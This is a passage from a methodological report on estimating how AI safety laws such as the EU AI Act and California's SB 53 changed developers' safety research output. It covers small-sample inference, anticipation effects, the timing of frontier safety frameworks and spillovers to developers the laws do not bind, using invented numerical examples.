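| Wild cluster bootstrap | Chance variation is symmetric and similar across developers | Fewer than about six developers are bound |
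| Synthetic control | A mix of unbound developers would have kept tracking the bound one | The bound developer is larger than all the others, or its history is short |

**The permutation test** is the easiest to work through by hand. Suppose the 4 bound developers in the invented example changed their output by 20, 14, 9 and 5 papers, and the 8 unbound ones by 15, 11, 8, 5, 3, 1, −1 and −2. The average changes are 12 and 5, as before.

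If the rule had no effect on any developer, these 12 changes would have been the same whichever developers it bound. There are

$$\binom{12}{4} = 495$$

ways to choose 4 developers out of 12. For each one, the researcher calculates the average change among the chosen 4 minus the average among the other 8. In 49 of the 495 cases, including the real one, the difference is at least 7 papers in one direction or the other. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect, is 49 / 495, or about 0.10. For a p-value below 0.05, the real assignment would have to be among the 24 most extreme.

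With 1 bound developer among 12, a permutation test has only 12 possible assignments, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Even a very large effect could not be significant at the 5 percent level. Alvarez and colleagues put the minimum at about 20 untreated units when only one is treated.

The test assumes that the developers are exchangeable, which a size threshold makes doubtful. In *Randomization Inference for Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, MacKinnon and Webb explain that if a policy could reach only units with certain characteristics, the imaginary assignments should also treat only those units. Taken literally, this rules out the test for a compute threshold, because if the law binds every developer above the threshold and none below, the real assignment is the only one allowed.

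The test can produce too many false positives because large developers' output varies more. Suppose the standard deviation of the changes is 9 papers for bound developers and 4 for unbound ones. The true standard error is then 4.7 papers, but the spread across the 495 assignments would imply about 3.8, so a test intended to have a 5 percent false positive rate would have one of roughly 12 percent. Limiting the test to developers of similar size reduces this problem but leaves fewer assignments. With 4 bound developers and only 2 comparable unbound ones, there are 15 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.067.

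MacKinnon and Webb also test a version that ranks the differences after dividing each by its standard error. This version usually has a more accurate false positive rate when at least two units are treated, but it is less likely to detect a real effect.

**Conley and Taber's method**, from *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, is closely related. Adding unbound developers never removes the chance variation in the few bound ones, but the unbound developers can show how large that variation usually is. A researcher measures how far each unbound developer's change is from the unbound average, repeatedly draws four of these deviations and averages them, and checks how often the result is as large as the estimate. When Conley and Taber applied the method to state scholarship programmes, the confidence intervals were substantially wider than standard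 ones.

The method needs many unbound developers, and eight deviations give only a rough estimate of chance variation. A slightly modified version is the better choice here because Alvarez and colleagues show that it is exactly a permutation test and remains valid in small samples. It still requires equal variation across developers. If variation is unequal, whether false positives become more or less common can depend on whether output is measured in papers or percentages. If papers appear at random at an average of 10 a year, the yearly standard deviation is about 3.2 papers, or 32 percent. At an average of 20, it is 4.5 papers, or 22 percent. Larger developers therefore vary more in papers but less in percentages, so with larger bound developers the method would tend to find too many effects in papers and too few in percentages.

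Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that estimates how variation depends on size, then rescales the deviations. With eight unbound developers, all smaller than the bound ones, this correction would require extrapolating from very little data.

**The wild cluster bootstrap** shows how large the estimated effect tends to be by chance, by re-estimating it on thousands of artificial datasets. A researcher first fits the regression with the rule's effect set to zero and keeps each developer's residuals, the differences between its actual and predicted output. To create each dataset, the researcher randomly decides for each developer whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals, then adds the residuals to the predictions.

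With few bound developers, this method tends to miss real effects, the opposite fault to that of clustered standard errors. Because the regression sets the effect to zero, any real effect ends up in the bound developers' residuals. A larger effect therefore also spreads out the artificial estimates, which makes the actual estimate look less unusual. According to Alvarez and colleagues, when there are many unbound units the bootstrap can behave like a test that reverses only the signs of the bound developers' individual estimates. With four bound developers, such a test has 16 combinations of signs, and reversing all four gives an estimate of the same size, so the p-value can't fall below 2/16, or 0.125. Reaching 5 percent takes at least six bound developers. Even then, *Randomization Inference* (2024) points out that the bootstrap's known guarantees for small numbers of clusters require the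 clusters to be alike in restrictive ways.

**Synthetic control** builds a separate comparison for each bound developer. In its usual form, it chooses weights $w_j$ for the unbound developers, none negative and together adding to 1, that minimise

$$\sum_{t < b} \Big( Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt} \Big)^2.$$

Synthetic control finds the weighted average of unbound developers whose output was closest to a bound developer's before the rule. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards. Suppose a bound developer published 12, 16 and 20 papers in the three years before a rule, while one unbound developer published 10, 12 and 14 and another published 14, 20 and 26. Weighting the two unbound developers equally matches the bound developer exactly. If they publish 16 and 34 papers after the rule, their average is 25, so if the bound developer publishes 32, the estimated effect is 7 papers.

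If a bound developer writes 40 safety papers a year and no unbound one writes more than 18, no weighted average of the unbound developers can match it. Subtracting each developer's pre-rule average from its yearly counts removes the difference in level, but the weighted average must still reproduce the growth of a much larger company. Even a close match may be luck when eight weights are fitted to only four or five years of data.

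To judge significance, a researcher can compare the gap after the rule with the gaps in earlier periods. This test allows large and small developers to vary by different amounts, but it assumes that chance variation behaves the same way over time, which is doubtful in a field that has changed as much as AI. With six yearly observations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, and reaching 0.05 takes 20 periods.

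With 4 bound and 8 unbound developers, the permutation test is probably the best main test, with a second version limited to developers of similar size. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that researchers could also report p-values from every method with believable assumptions. Relying on the largest p-value is safe if at least one method is valid, but including a method that can't reach significance with 4 bound developers would guarantee a null result.

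### How large an effect the study could detect

If the developers' changes have a standard deviation of 6 papers, the standard error in the example is

$$6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 3.7 \text{ papers}.$$

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and the true effect must be another 0.84 above that threshold for the estimate to exceed it 80 percent of the time. With a standard error of 3.7 papers, the effect must be 2.8 × 3.7, or about 10 papers, which is more than the example's 7. If a rule really added 7 papers per developer, the study would find a significant result only about half the time.

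We would therefore learn little from an insignificant result. With an estimate of 7 papers, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 14. A significant result could also mislead, because an estimate has to exceed about 7.2 papers to be significant. If the true effect were 3 papers, every significant positive estimate would be more than twice the true effect.

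Adding more unbound developers would help only a little. Even with unlimited unbound developers, the standard error would be 6 × √(1/4) = 3 papers, and the smallest detectable effect would be 8.4 papers. Detecting an effect of 7 papers would take about 12 bound and 12 unbound developers, and the state laws don't bind that many. Reducing the noise would help more. If the standard deviation fell from 6 papers to 4, perhaps partly because hand-checking removed classification errors, the smallest detectable effect would be just under 7 papers.

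### More years or smaller units

Extra years can reduce the noise, but only if good and bad years average out. If each developer's output varies independently from year to year around its expected level, comparing three-year averages before and after the rule would lower the smallest detectable effect from about 10 papers to 6.

An unexpected rise in research output probably tends to last, because a developer that hires ten safety researchers this year will usually still employ most of them next year. In the extreme case, every chance change is permanent and new ones occur each year. Using three-year averages would then raise the smallest detectable effect to about 15 papers, because longer windows give developers' output more time to diverge. Karim and colleagues cite Weiss (2024), which found that adding periods can reduce power. A longer window also includes more AI laws. Quarterly data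 add observations without lengthening the window, but neighbouring quarters are even more closely related than neighbouring years.

Splitting each developer into teams has a similar limitation. If each of the 4 bound developers had five safety teams, a dataset would contain 20 bound teams, but the teams at one company share a budget, executives, lawyers and a publication policy. They also become bound on the same day. Suppose the changes at any two teams in the same company have a correlation of 0.5. The true variance of the bound teams' average is then

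$$1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5 = 3$$

times what it would be for independent teams, so a standard error that treated them as independent would have to be about 1.7 times larger. If the teams moved in perfect step, *Cluster-Robust Inference* notes, each company would contain only one independent observation, however many teams it had. Clustering by developer accounts for the correlation, but it brings the analysis back to four bound clusters. Team-level data are still worth collecting because they let a researcher compare research that a rule targets with other research at the same company.

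## Date the response when developers act before the rule applies

Event studies usually use the last year before a rule takes effect as the baseline. If the developers it covers start preparing before then, the baseline already includes part of the effect, so researchers need to date the start of the response as well as the start of the legal duty.

### Why developers act early, and why they may wait

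Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, consider early responses plausible when people look ahead, can find out about a coming policy, and gain something by acting before it takes effect. Large AI developers easily meet the first two conditions. They employ staff who follow bills, and several took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, so they knew roughly what it would contain before the duties began.

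Developers can also gain from acting early. A new test for a dangerous ability may take a year or more to develop, so a developer that starts on the day the rule applies may be late. A company that already publishes a safety framework can offer it to legislators as a template, and will find a law based on its own practice easy to comply with. Business customers may also ask for evidence of compliance before the rule applies, because they don't want to build a product on a model that could soon break the law.

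But a developer that expects a delay or repeal has reason to wait, as some may have done after President Trump's order against state AI laws. California's SB 53 also lets the state penalise large developers that break their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little until the law's meaning is clear.

Early responses can be the opposite of the rule's later effect. Malani and Reif cite a case in which landowners killed endangered animals on their land before a law could stop them building there. A developer might similarly have rushed a model onto the EU market before 2 August 2025, because models released there before that date have two more years to comply. If the rush took staff away from safety research, the baseline would be too low and the estimated effect too high.

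### Several readings of the same numbers

The invented example has so far covered the year before the rule took effect and the year after. Suppose legislators proposed the rule a year before it took effect, and a researcher also has data for the year before the proposal.

| Invented example | Before the proposal | Between proposal and start | After the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bound developers | 12 | 20 | 32 |
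| 8 unbound developers | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Gap between the groups | 4 | 10 | 17 |

Measured from the middle year, the effect is 17 − 10 = 7 papers, as before. But the gap had already grown by 6 papers by then, and the size of the effect depends on why it grew.

If the bound developers gained the 6 papers by preparing for the rule, the gain is anticipation, and the gap would have stayed at 4 without the rule. The effect is then 17 − 4 = 13. If they were pulling ahead for other reasons and would have gained another 6 papers the next year, the gap would have reached 16 anyway, and the effect is 17 − 16 = 1. If the early gain was unrelated to the rule, happened once and lasted, as it might after a single round of hiring, the gap would have stayed at 10, and the effect is 17 − 10 = 7.

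Mixtures are possible too. If a share $m$ of the early gain was anticipation and the rest was a trend that would have continued, the effect is

$$\tau = 1 + 12m.$$

Every value of $m$ from 0 to 1 fits the six averages in the table exactly, so the data alone can't choose between them.

The estimates disagree even more in percentage terms. Bound developers published 1.5 times as many papers as unbound ones in the first year and twice as many in the second. If the ratio would have stayed at 1.5 without the rule, bound developers would have published 22.5 papers in the third year, and the effect is 9.5 papers. If the ratio would have risen by a third again, they would have published 40, and the effect is −8.

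A constant gap between the groups before the rule applies wouldn't exclude anticipation either. Malani and Reif describe two states whose doctors both expect a reform that only one state then adopts. Both groups respond early, so their trends match. The same could happen if a developer prepared for New York's original bill and then escaped the full duties when the state switched to a revenue test.

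### Move the baseline or drop the interim

The simplest remedy is to use an earlier base period. With the year before the proposal as the base, the estimates are 6 papers for the middle year and 13 for the year after the rule took effect. The documentation for a statistical function, *event study*, gives the example of a policy that starts in 2012, to which people could plausibly respond up to two years early. The researcher labels their group as treated from 2010.

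Allowing for anticipation requires a stronger parallel-trends assumption. Sant'Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, points out that the researcher must assume trends would also have been parallel over some of the years before the policy. He adds that if both assumptions fail, the failure may not be detectable in the data. In the example, the two groups would have to have grown in parallel for two years rather than one.

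The base period for the AI laws should be 2023 or earlier, because large developers may already have been preparing for the EU's threshold or California's SB 1047 in 2024. It is hard to believe that, without the laws, OpenAI and a small start-up would have increased their output by the same number of papers over the following three years.

A researcher can also drop the interim between the rule's proposal and its start. With three years of data, this gives the same estimate of 13 and avoids the common mistake of averaging all the earlier years into one "before" period. Averaging here would give a gap of 7 and an estimate of 10, which is too low if the early gain was anticipation and too high if it was a trend. However, dropping the interim leaves out the extra papers from that period. If they were anticipation, the rule added 6 + 13 = 19 papers per bound developer over the two years, and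 Malani and Reif would count all 19 as its effect.

### Model what developers expected

Malani and Reif instead build expectations into the regression. In one version, output depends on whether the rule is in force now and on how likely people think it is to be in force later, with distant years counting for less:

$$Y_t = \beta d_t + \beta \sum_{j \ge 1} \theta^j E_t[d_{t+j}] + e_t.$$

Here $d_t$ is 1 when the rule is in force, $E_t$ is the expectation held in year $t$, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next year relative to this one. Once a permanent rule is in force, its yearly effect is $\beta/(1-\theta)$. If developers fully expected the rule $k$ years before it took force, its effect in that year is $\theta^k$ times as large.

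They applied this to American states that capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a wrongdoer. The number of doctors rose before states adopted the caps. In their preferred specification, the estimated effect on the number of doctors was 1.1 percent when the regression ignored anticipation and 1.5 percent when it included indicators for the years just before adoption. Versions of the model above gave estimates of up to 2.6 percent, though some versions showed no significant effect.

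Malani and Reif's evidence for anticipation came mostly from outside the regression. Two Pennsylvania newspapers mentioned "tort reform" in 84 articles before the state adopted its cap in January 1997, and the campaign for caps grew out of lawsuits that had little to do with medicine. They still say they have no test that sharply separates anticipation from other causes of an early rise.

The model's estimates also depend on when developers began to expect the rule. In the invented example, if they first expected it when legislators proposed it, the rule's yearly effect is 13 papers and $\theta$ is 6/13. If they had fully expected it a year earlier, the same data give a $\theta$ of 6/7 and an effect of 49 papers, which is more than the 32 papers published by the developers bound by the rule. A study of AI developers would need direct evidence of expectations, such as a survey of policy staff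 or archived prediction-market prices for a bill. It would also need more years of data than most AI datasets have, since all of Malani and Reif's estimates lost statistical significance with fewer than three years on either side of a reform.

### Why passing a test for earlier trends isn't enough

Many researchers test whether the gap between the groups changed significantly before the rule and treat an insignificant result as support for parallel trends. In the example, with the middle year as the baseline, the event-study estimate for the first year is 4 − 10 = −6. The standard error calculated earlier was about 3.7 papers, so −6 is not significant at the 5 percent level. The study would pass the test, even though the early change is large enough to move the estimated effect from 7 to 1 or 13.

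Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* shows that this problem is general. Suppose the developers bound by the rule were gaining 6 papers a year on the others for unrelated reasons, and the rule had no effect. The test would detect the trend only about 37 percent of the time. By symmetry, the regression would also show a significant effect of the rule about 37 percent of the time.

The average error can be larger among studies that pass the test than among all studies. The estimates before and after the rule both subtract the same baseline year, so their errors tend to move together. A study that passes because chance hid some of the earlier trend will therefore tend to overstate the later effect. If chance variation is independent and equally large each year, the average error in the example is 6 papers across all studies and about 7.1 among those that pass.

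Roth examined 12 papers from three leading economics journals and calculated the steady trend that each paper's test for pre-existing trends would detect only half the time. In the worst case, that trend would produce an error larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95 percent confidence interval would contain the true effect 24 percent of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out. Roth recommends calculating this and using knowledge of the setting to argue how trends might differ.

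The test does not cause this harm when parallel trends hold. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that inference after passing the test is then valid, though conservative. The same paper warns that choosing which treated groups to keep by looking at their earlier trends brings the bias back. A researcher with four bound developers would be tempted to do this if one developer's earlier trend did not fit. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue that parallel earlier trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the method's assumption, which concerns the period after the rule.

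### Put bounds on the trend

Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed replacing the pass-or-fail test with a range. As Roth and colleagues explain, the researcher sets a limit on how much the later departure from parallel trends could differ from the earlier one, then reports every effect consistent with that limit. Let $\delta$ again be the extra growth that developers bound by the rule would have had without it in its first year. The effect is $7 - \delta$, and the earlier relative gain was 6.

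One way to limit $\delta$ is to assume that it is at most $\bar{M}$ times as large as the earlier gain, in either direction. With $\bar{M} = 0.5$ the effect lies between 4 and 10 papers, and with $\bar{M} = 1$ between 1 and 13. The effect stays positive until $\bar{M}$ reaches about 1.17, so a sceptic would have to believe that $\delta$ was at least about 17 percent larger than the earlier gain.

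The other kind limits how sharply the trend can bend. If $\delta$ can differ from 6 by at most $M$ papers, the effect lies between $1 - M$ and $1 + M$. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out that setting $M = 0$ extends the earlier trend in a straight line. The effect is then exactly 1. With $M = 3$, the range is −2 to 4. So the conclusion that the rule raised output looks fairly robust under the first limit and very sensitive to the choice of $M$ under the second. A researcher has to use what is known about the developers to argue for one of the two limits.

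These ranges ignore chance variation, and including it widens them. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line raises the standard error from 3.7 to about 6.4 papers, so the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 1 runs from about −11 to 13. The method also takes its standard errors from the event study, so having few bound developers causes the same problems here.

The bounds don't separate anticipation from a trend either. They treat the whole early gain as a departure from parallel trends, so if the gain came from developers preparing for the rule, the second kind of limit removes part of the rule's effect from the estimate. It is better to calculate the bounds from years before the proposal, if the data go back that far.

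### Use surprises to tell preparation from a trend

A veto or a court ruling can change what developers expect without changing anything else about them. If they were preparing for the blocked rule, the preparation should stop, while a trend with other causes should continue.

The size of the response depends on how surprising the news is, so news that everyone expected should change nothing. Suppose developers think a bill has a 60 percent chance of becoming law, prepare in proportion to that chance, and have written 6 extra papers. They would have written 10 if they had been certain it would pass. A signature should then add only 4 papers, while a veto should remove the reason for 6.

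| Surprise | If early gains were preparation | If they were a separate trend | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Developers it would have bound stop pulling ahead | They keep pulling ahead | The EU had adopted its own duties that June |
| New York's switch to a revenue test, from December 2025 | Developers released from the full duties cut back | No change | There may be almost no such developers |
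| Federal order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Developers under state laws cut back relative to those under EU duties alone | No change | The EU-only group has perhaps four members |
| EU delay to duties on high-risk systems, 2026 | Companies that supply such systems slow down | No change | Few of them do frontier safety research |

The SB 1047 veto is the most useful of these because it stopped a law for a time rather than making its future less certain. Even so, the test is weak when the outcome is papers, which would react more slowly than job postings. A laboratory that has built a new evaluation will probably still publish it, so the gap may stop growing without shrinking. If a veto had stopped the invented rule at the end of the middle year, the gap the next year would be about 10 under anticipation and 16 under a continuing trend, a difference of only 1.6 standard errors.

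A court ruling that suspended a state law would work the same way, and a later reversal would give a second test in the opposite direction. Malani and Reif caution that such events can show that expectations affect behaviour, but not by how much unless researchers also know what people expected.

### The record of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are a good place to try this out, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and the dates of every version are public. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected all the versions that twelve developers had released. Set beside the legal dates and the voluntary commitments, they look like this:

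| Date | Framework | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first | Three months before EU negotiators agreed the compute threshold |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first, as a beta | The EU agreement |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first | Seoul commitments, 21 May |
| June and July 2024 | Naver's and Magic's first | EU AI Act adopted, 13 June |
| February 2025 | First from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (a draft) | Deadline for the Seoul commitments |
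| August and September 2025 | xAI's final version; DeepMind's third | EU duties began, 2 August |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's separate compliance framework; a new xAI version | SB 53 took effect, 1 January 2026 |
| February to July 2026 | Revisions by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI | EU enforcement powers began, 2 August 2026 |

All twelve developers, including the five that the state laws very likely bind, had therefore published at least a draft framework before any of these laws required one. A study of whether SB 53 caused large developers to publish frameworks would find an effect of zero if its baseline were any date after February 2025.

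Seven of the twelve first frameworks appeared within about two weeks of each other around the Paris summit in February 2025, which suggests that a voluntary promise was the immediate cause of the timing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the commitments recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as the Paris summit.

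The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that most signatories had missed some part of the promise. A December 2025 copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Mistral had by then signed the EU's Code, which requires a framework but lets the company send it to the regulator without publishing it, so a public list can miss a document written because of the law.

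It is harder to tell whether the companies made the promise because they expected laws. The earliest frameworks are evidence against simple compliance, since Anthropic published its framework before the EU had agreed on a threshold. They fit better with companies hoping to shape the rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the Seoul commitments drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and California later made the same kind of document compulsory. But the record would look the same if the companies had only wanted to manage their own risks.

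The base period matters for revisions too. By a count of Zhu's list, the five developers that the state laws very likely bind released 7 labelled versions in the first half of 2025, 3 in the second half and 7 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 count is more than double the count for the six months just before SB 53, but the same as a year earlier. The early 2025 count includes the rush before the Paris summit, and Anthropic alone released 4 of the 7 versions in 2026, so neither comparison is strong evidence of the law's effect.

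The contents of the frameworks show clearer signs of a response to the legal dates. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve, explaining in its change log that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a review at least once a year, so a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. In June 2026, a month before EU enforcement began, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its models could give dishonest answers in a test. The replacement is a general criterion for "systemic risk", the EU's term.

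At Anthropic, some of the influence seems to run from the voluntary policy to the legal compliance framework. According to the framework's change log, the company revised a risk threshold in July 2026 to match the voluntary policy. Anthropic also moved some security-audit commitments from the voluntary policy to the framework, so a researcher who tracked only the voluntary policy would record them as dropped.

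Zhu compared the texts commitment by commitment. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated them. The share was 78 percent in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent in later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The figures leave out 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision, so they don't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Language models did much of the coding, and no one other than Zhu checked it.

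Nearly every large developer already has a framework, so a study of SB 53 would be more informative if it measured what the frameworks contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) provide a baseline from just before the law took effect in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 percent, while a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the laws had plenty of room to raise the standard.

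## Account for effects on developers the rule does not bind

Cohere, Magic and Naver had all published safety frameworks by February 2025, although the American state laws probably don't bind any of them. If a law changes how much safety research such companies do, they no longer show what the bound developers would have done without the law. The estimate for the bound developers is then wrong, and the estimate of the research added across the whole field can be much further off.

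### The effect on total research

In the invented example, the 4 bound developers added 12 papers each on average, and the 8 unbound ones added 5 each. The simple estimate is 7 papers per bound developer, or 4 × 7 = 28 in total.

Suppose 2 of the unbound group's 5 added papers came from the rule, perhaps because those developers built on methods that bound developers had published. Without the rule, the unbound developers would have added 3 papers. Under parallel trends, so would the bound ones. The effect on each bound developer is 12 − 3 = 9, and the total is

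$$4 \times 9 + 8 \times 2 = 52.$$

Now suppose the bound developers responded by hiring researchers away from the unbound ones, which cost each unbound developer 2 papers. Without the rule, the unbound developers would have added 7 papers, so the effect on each bound developer is 12 − 7 = 5. The total is

$$4 \times 5 - 8 \times 2 = 4.$$

The rule mostly moved research from one group of companies to the other. Both stories fit the same four averages.

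If $s$ is again the rule's average effect on an unbound developer, the rule's total effect is $28 + 12s$ papers. Raising $s$ by one paper adds 12 to the total because it raises the implied effect on each of the 4 bound developers and the effect on each of the 8 unbound ones by one paper. If the rule reduced each unbound developer's output by about 2.3 papers on average, it would have added nothing to the field's output, even though the simple estimate would still be 7.

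### How a rule affects unbound developers

| Channel | Unbound developers' safety output | Estimate for bound developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers reuse published safety methods | Up, unless copying replaces their own research | Too low, or too high if copying replaces research |
| Developers apply one policy worldwide | Up in products or markets outside the law | Too low, if the study compares products or markets |
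| Customers or investors ask for the same safeguards | Up | Too low |
| Other governments copy the rule | Up, if the copy binds the comparison group | Too low |
| Bound developers hire researchers away | Down | Too high |
| Rivals gain by spending less on safety | Down | Too high |

Published methods spread easily because anyone can read the papers. An unbound developer might adapt a competitor's test for dangerous abilities and publish the results. But using that test could also save it from inventing one, so its models could become safer while its paper count fell. Developers can also reuse whole policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, and secondarily on SB 53 and the common elements of existing company policies.

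The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards to other markets. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) explains her distinction between two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies apply EU standards everywhere because keeping separate versions of a product costs more. In the de jure form, other governments use EU law as a template.

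The de facto version doesn't bias a study that compares whole companies. If EU law leads OpenAI to test a model that it also sells in America, the extra research is part of OpenAI's response to the law. A study that compares a company's European products with its American ones would be biased, because the rule affects both.

When one government copies another's law, the copy biases the estimate downwards if it binds developers in the comparison group. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) points out that New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text as California's SB 53. But the RAISE Act binds much the same large developers as SB 53, so it mostly doesn't affect the comparison group. It could instead make the effect of SB 53 appear to grow in 2027.

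Customers and investors can have a similar influence without any new law. A bank that receives a safety report from one AI supplier may start asking its other suppliers for one, and an investor may ask a start-up to prepare for rules it will face once it grows. These requests probably produce more documents than research, so the bias should be larger in a study that measures evaluations than in one that measures papers.

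When bound developers hire researchers from unbound ones, the gap between the two groups widens even if the field's total output doesn't change. If a researcher who writes 2 papers a year makes this move, the bound group gains 2 papers a year and the unbound group loses 2, so the gap widens by 4. This effect is likely to be strongest soon after a rule is introduced, before universities can train more specialists.

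Competition can also reduce safety work at unbound developers. While a bound developer runs the required tests, an unbound rival might cut its own testing to release a model sooner. Bound developers may then relax their standards. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. If bound developers do less because their rivals do less, their reduction lowers the rule's true effect on them and does not bias the estimate.

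Bound developers also affect one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not identify the firms or the types of incident involved.

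Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows how these effects enter the estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = d + p - s.$$

$d$ is the rule's effect on a developer if it were the only one bound, and $p$ is what bound developers gain or lose because others are bound too. A legislature that wants to know how its law affected the bound group needs $d + p$, which is 9 papers in the first scenario. Separating $d$ from $p$ would require bound developers with no links to other bound developers, and there may be none.

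### Compare closely linked developers with distant ones

To estimate the spillover, a researcher needs some unbound developers that the rule affects and some that it doesn't. Economists often separate the two groups by distance. Butts developed his method for policies that apply inside a geographic boundary, but it also works with economic distance, such as links in a supply chain or steps in a network.

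Three kinds of link between an unbound AI developer and bound ones seem useful. The share of its safety researchers who moved to or from bound developers measures its exposure to hiring. The share of its safety citations that go to bound developers' papers measures how much it relies on their methods. The share of its sales in markets where bound developers compete measures its exposure to rivalry and to customers' demands.

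As with EU revenue shares, the researcher should use values from before the rule. Ranking developers on each link separately is also better, because a combined score could group a developer that loses staff with one that gains methods, and the two spillovers could cancel out.

Suppose 4 of the 8 unbound developers have close links to bound ones and added an average of 7 papers, while the other 4 have distant links and added an average of 3. The average across all 8 is still 5. If the distant developers are unaffected, the rule added an average of 7 − 3 = 4 papers at each close developer and 12 − 3 = 9 at each bound one. The rule's total effect is then 4 × 9 + 4 × 4 = 52 papers, as in the first scenario. In the hiring scenario, close developers would add an average of 3 papers and distant ones 7.

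Butts's estimator does this in a single regression. In the notation used here, it is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \tau\,(D_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \gamma\,\big((1 - D_i)\,S_i \times \text{Post}_t\big) + \epsilon_{it},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for developers close enough for the rule to affect them. In the example, $\tau$ is 9 and $\gamma$ is 4. A researcher with more data can replace $S_i$ with several distance bands, or "rings", and estimate a separate spillover for each. The method doesn't require a formula for how the effect fades with distance. It only requires a cut-off beyond which there is no effect.

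When the rule binds developers at different dates, Butts estimates the effects in two steps. The first step estimates each developer's fixed level and the common change in each period, using only observations in which a developer is neither bound nor exposed to spillovers. The second subtracts those estimates from all the data and averages the remainder separately for bound developers and exposed ones.

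The correction can be large. Butts reanalysed the effects of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American programme from the 1930s that built dams and supplied cheap electricity. In the simple comparison, the programme raised manufacturing employment by 5.6 percent a decade between 1940 and 2000. But nearby counties seem to have lost manufacturing jobs, perhaps because firms chose the Tennessee Valley instead. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 3.5 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. Farm jobs declined both inside the programme's area and nearby, so the correction increased the estimated loss from 5.1 to 7.4 percent a decade.

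The Tennessee Valley results also show how hard it is to choose a cut-off. Butts assumed that the programme had no effect beyond 200 miles, but the estimated manufacturing losses were no smaller at 150 to 200 miles than within 50 miles. If the losses continued past 200 miles, even the 3.5 percent estimate is too high.

### What these comparisons assume

This comparison assumes that safety output at bound, close and distant developers would have followed parallel trends without the rule. That assumption is hard to meet in AI because the developers most like the bound ones usually share their researchers, customers and methods. Small developers near a compute threshold are otherwise the best main comparison group, but they are likely to have close links to bound developers. A start-up that works in another language for local customers has fewer links, but its safety output may grow for different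 reasons.

Studies of Empowerment Zones, areas where the American government gave businesses tax incentives to reduce poverty, illustrate the trade-off. Busso and colleagues (2013) compared the zones with areas that qualified but were rejected, which were usually far away, and found large reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko (2010) compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Butts points out that both results make sense if the zones also reduced poverty just outside their borders. However, the rejected and neighbouring areas could also have had different trends, and we can't tell from the two estimates alone which explanation is right.

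The method also needs more data than most AI studies will have. If each developer's change has a standard deviation of 6 papers, as assumed earlier, using only the 4 distant developers as the comparison raises the standard error from 3.7 to 4.2 papers. The study could then reliably detect an effect on bound developers only if it were at least about 12 papers, up from 10. A real spillover of 4 papers would be statistically significant only about 16 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the total of 52 would be about −6 to 110.

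A study with so few developers shouldn't treat a statistically insignificant spillover estimate as evidence of no spillover. Reporting the total for a range of values of $s$, and using other evidence to narrow that range, would be more informative. For example, a researcher could trace where the bound developers' new safety staff worked before. If the bound developers hired 8 researchers from the unbound group who had each written 2 papers a year, the unbound developers would have lost 16 papers a year, or 2 per developer. This assumes that the unbound developers didn't replace those researchers and that the researchers would have stayed without the rule. Comparing the moves with the usual rate of staff moves would help check the second assumption.

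### When the rule affects every developer

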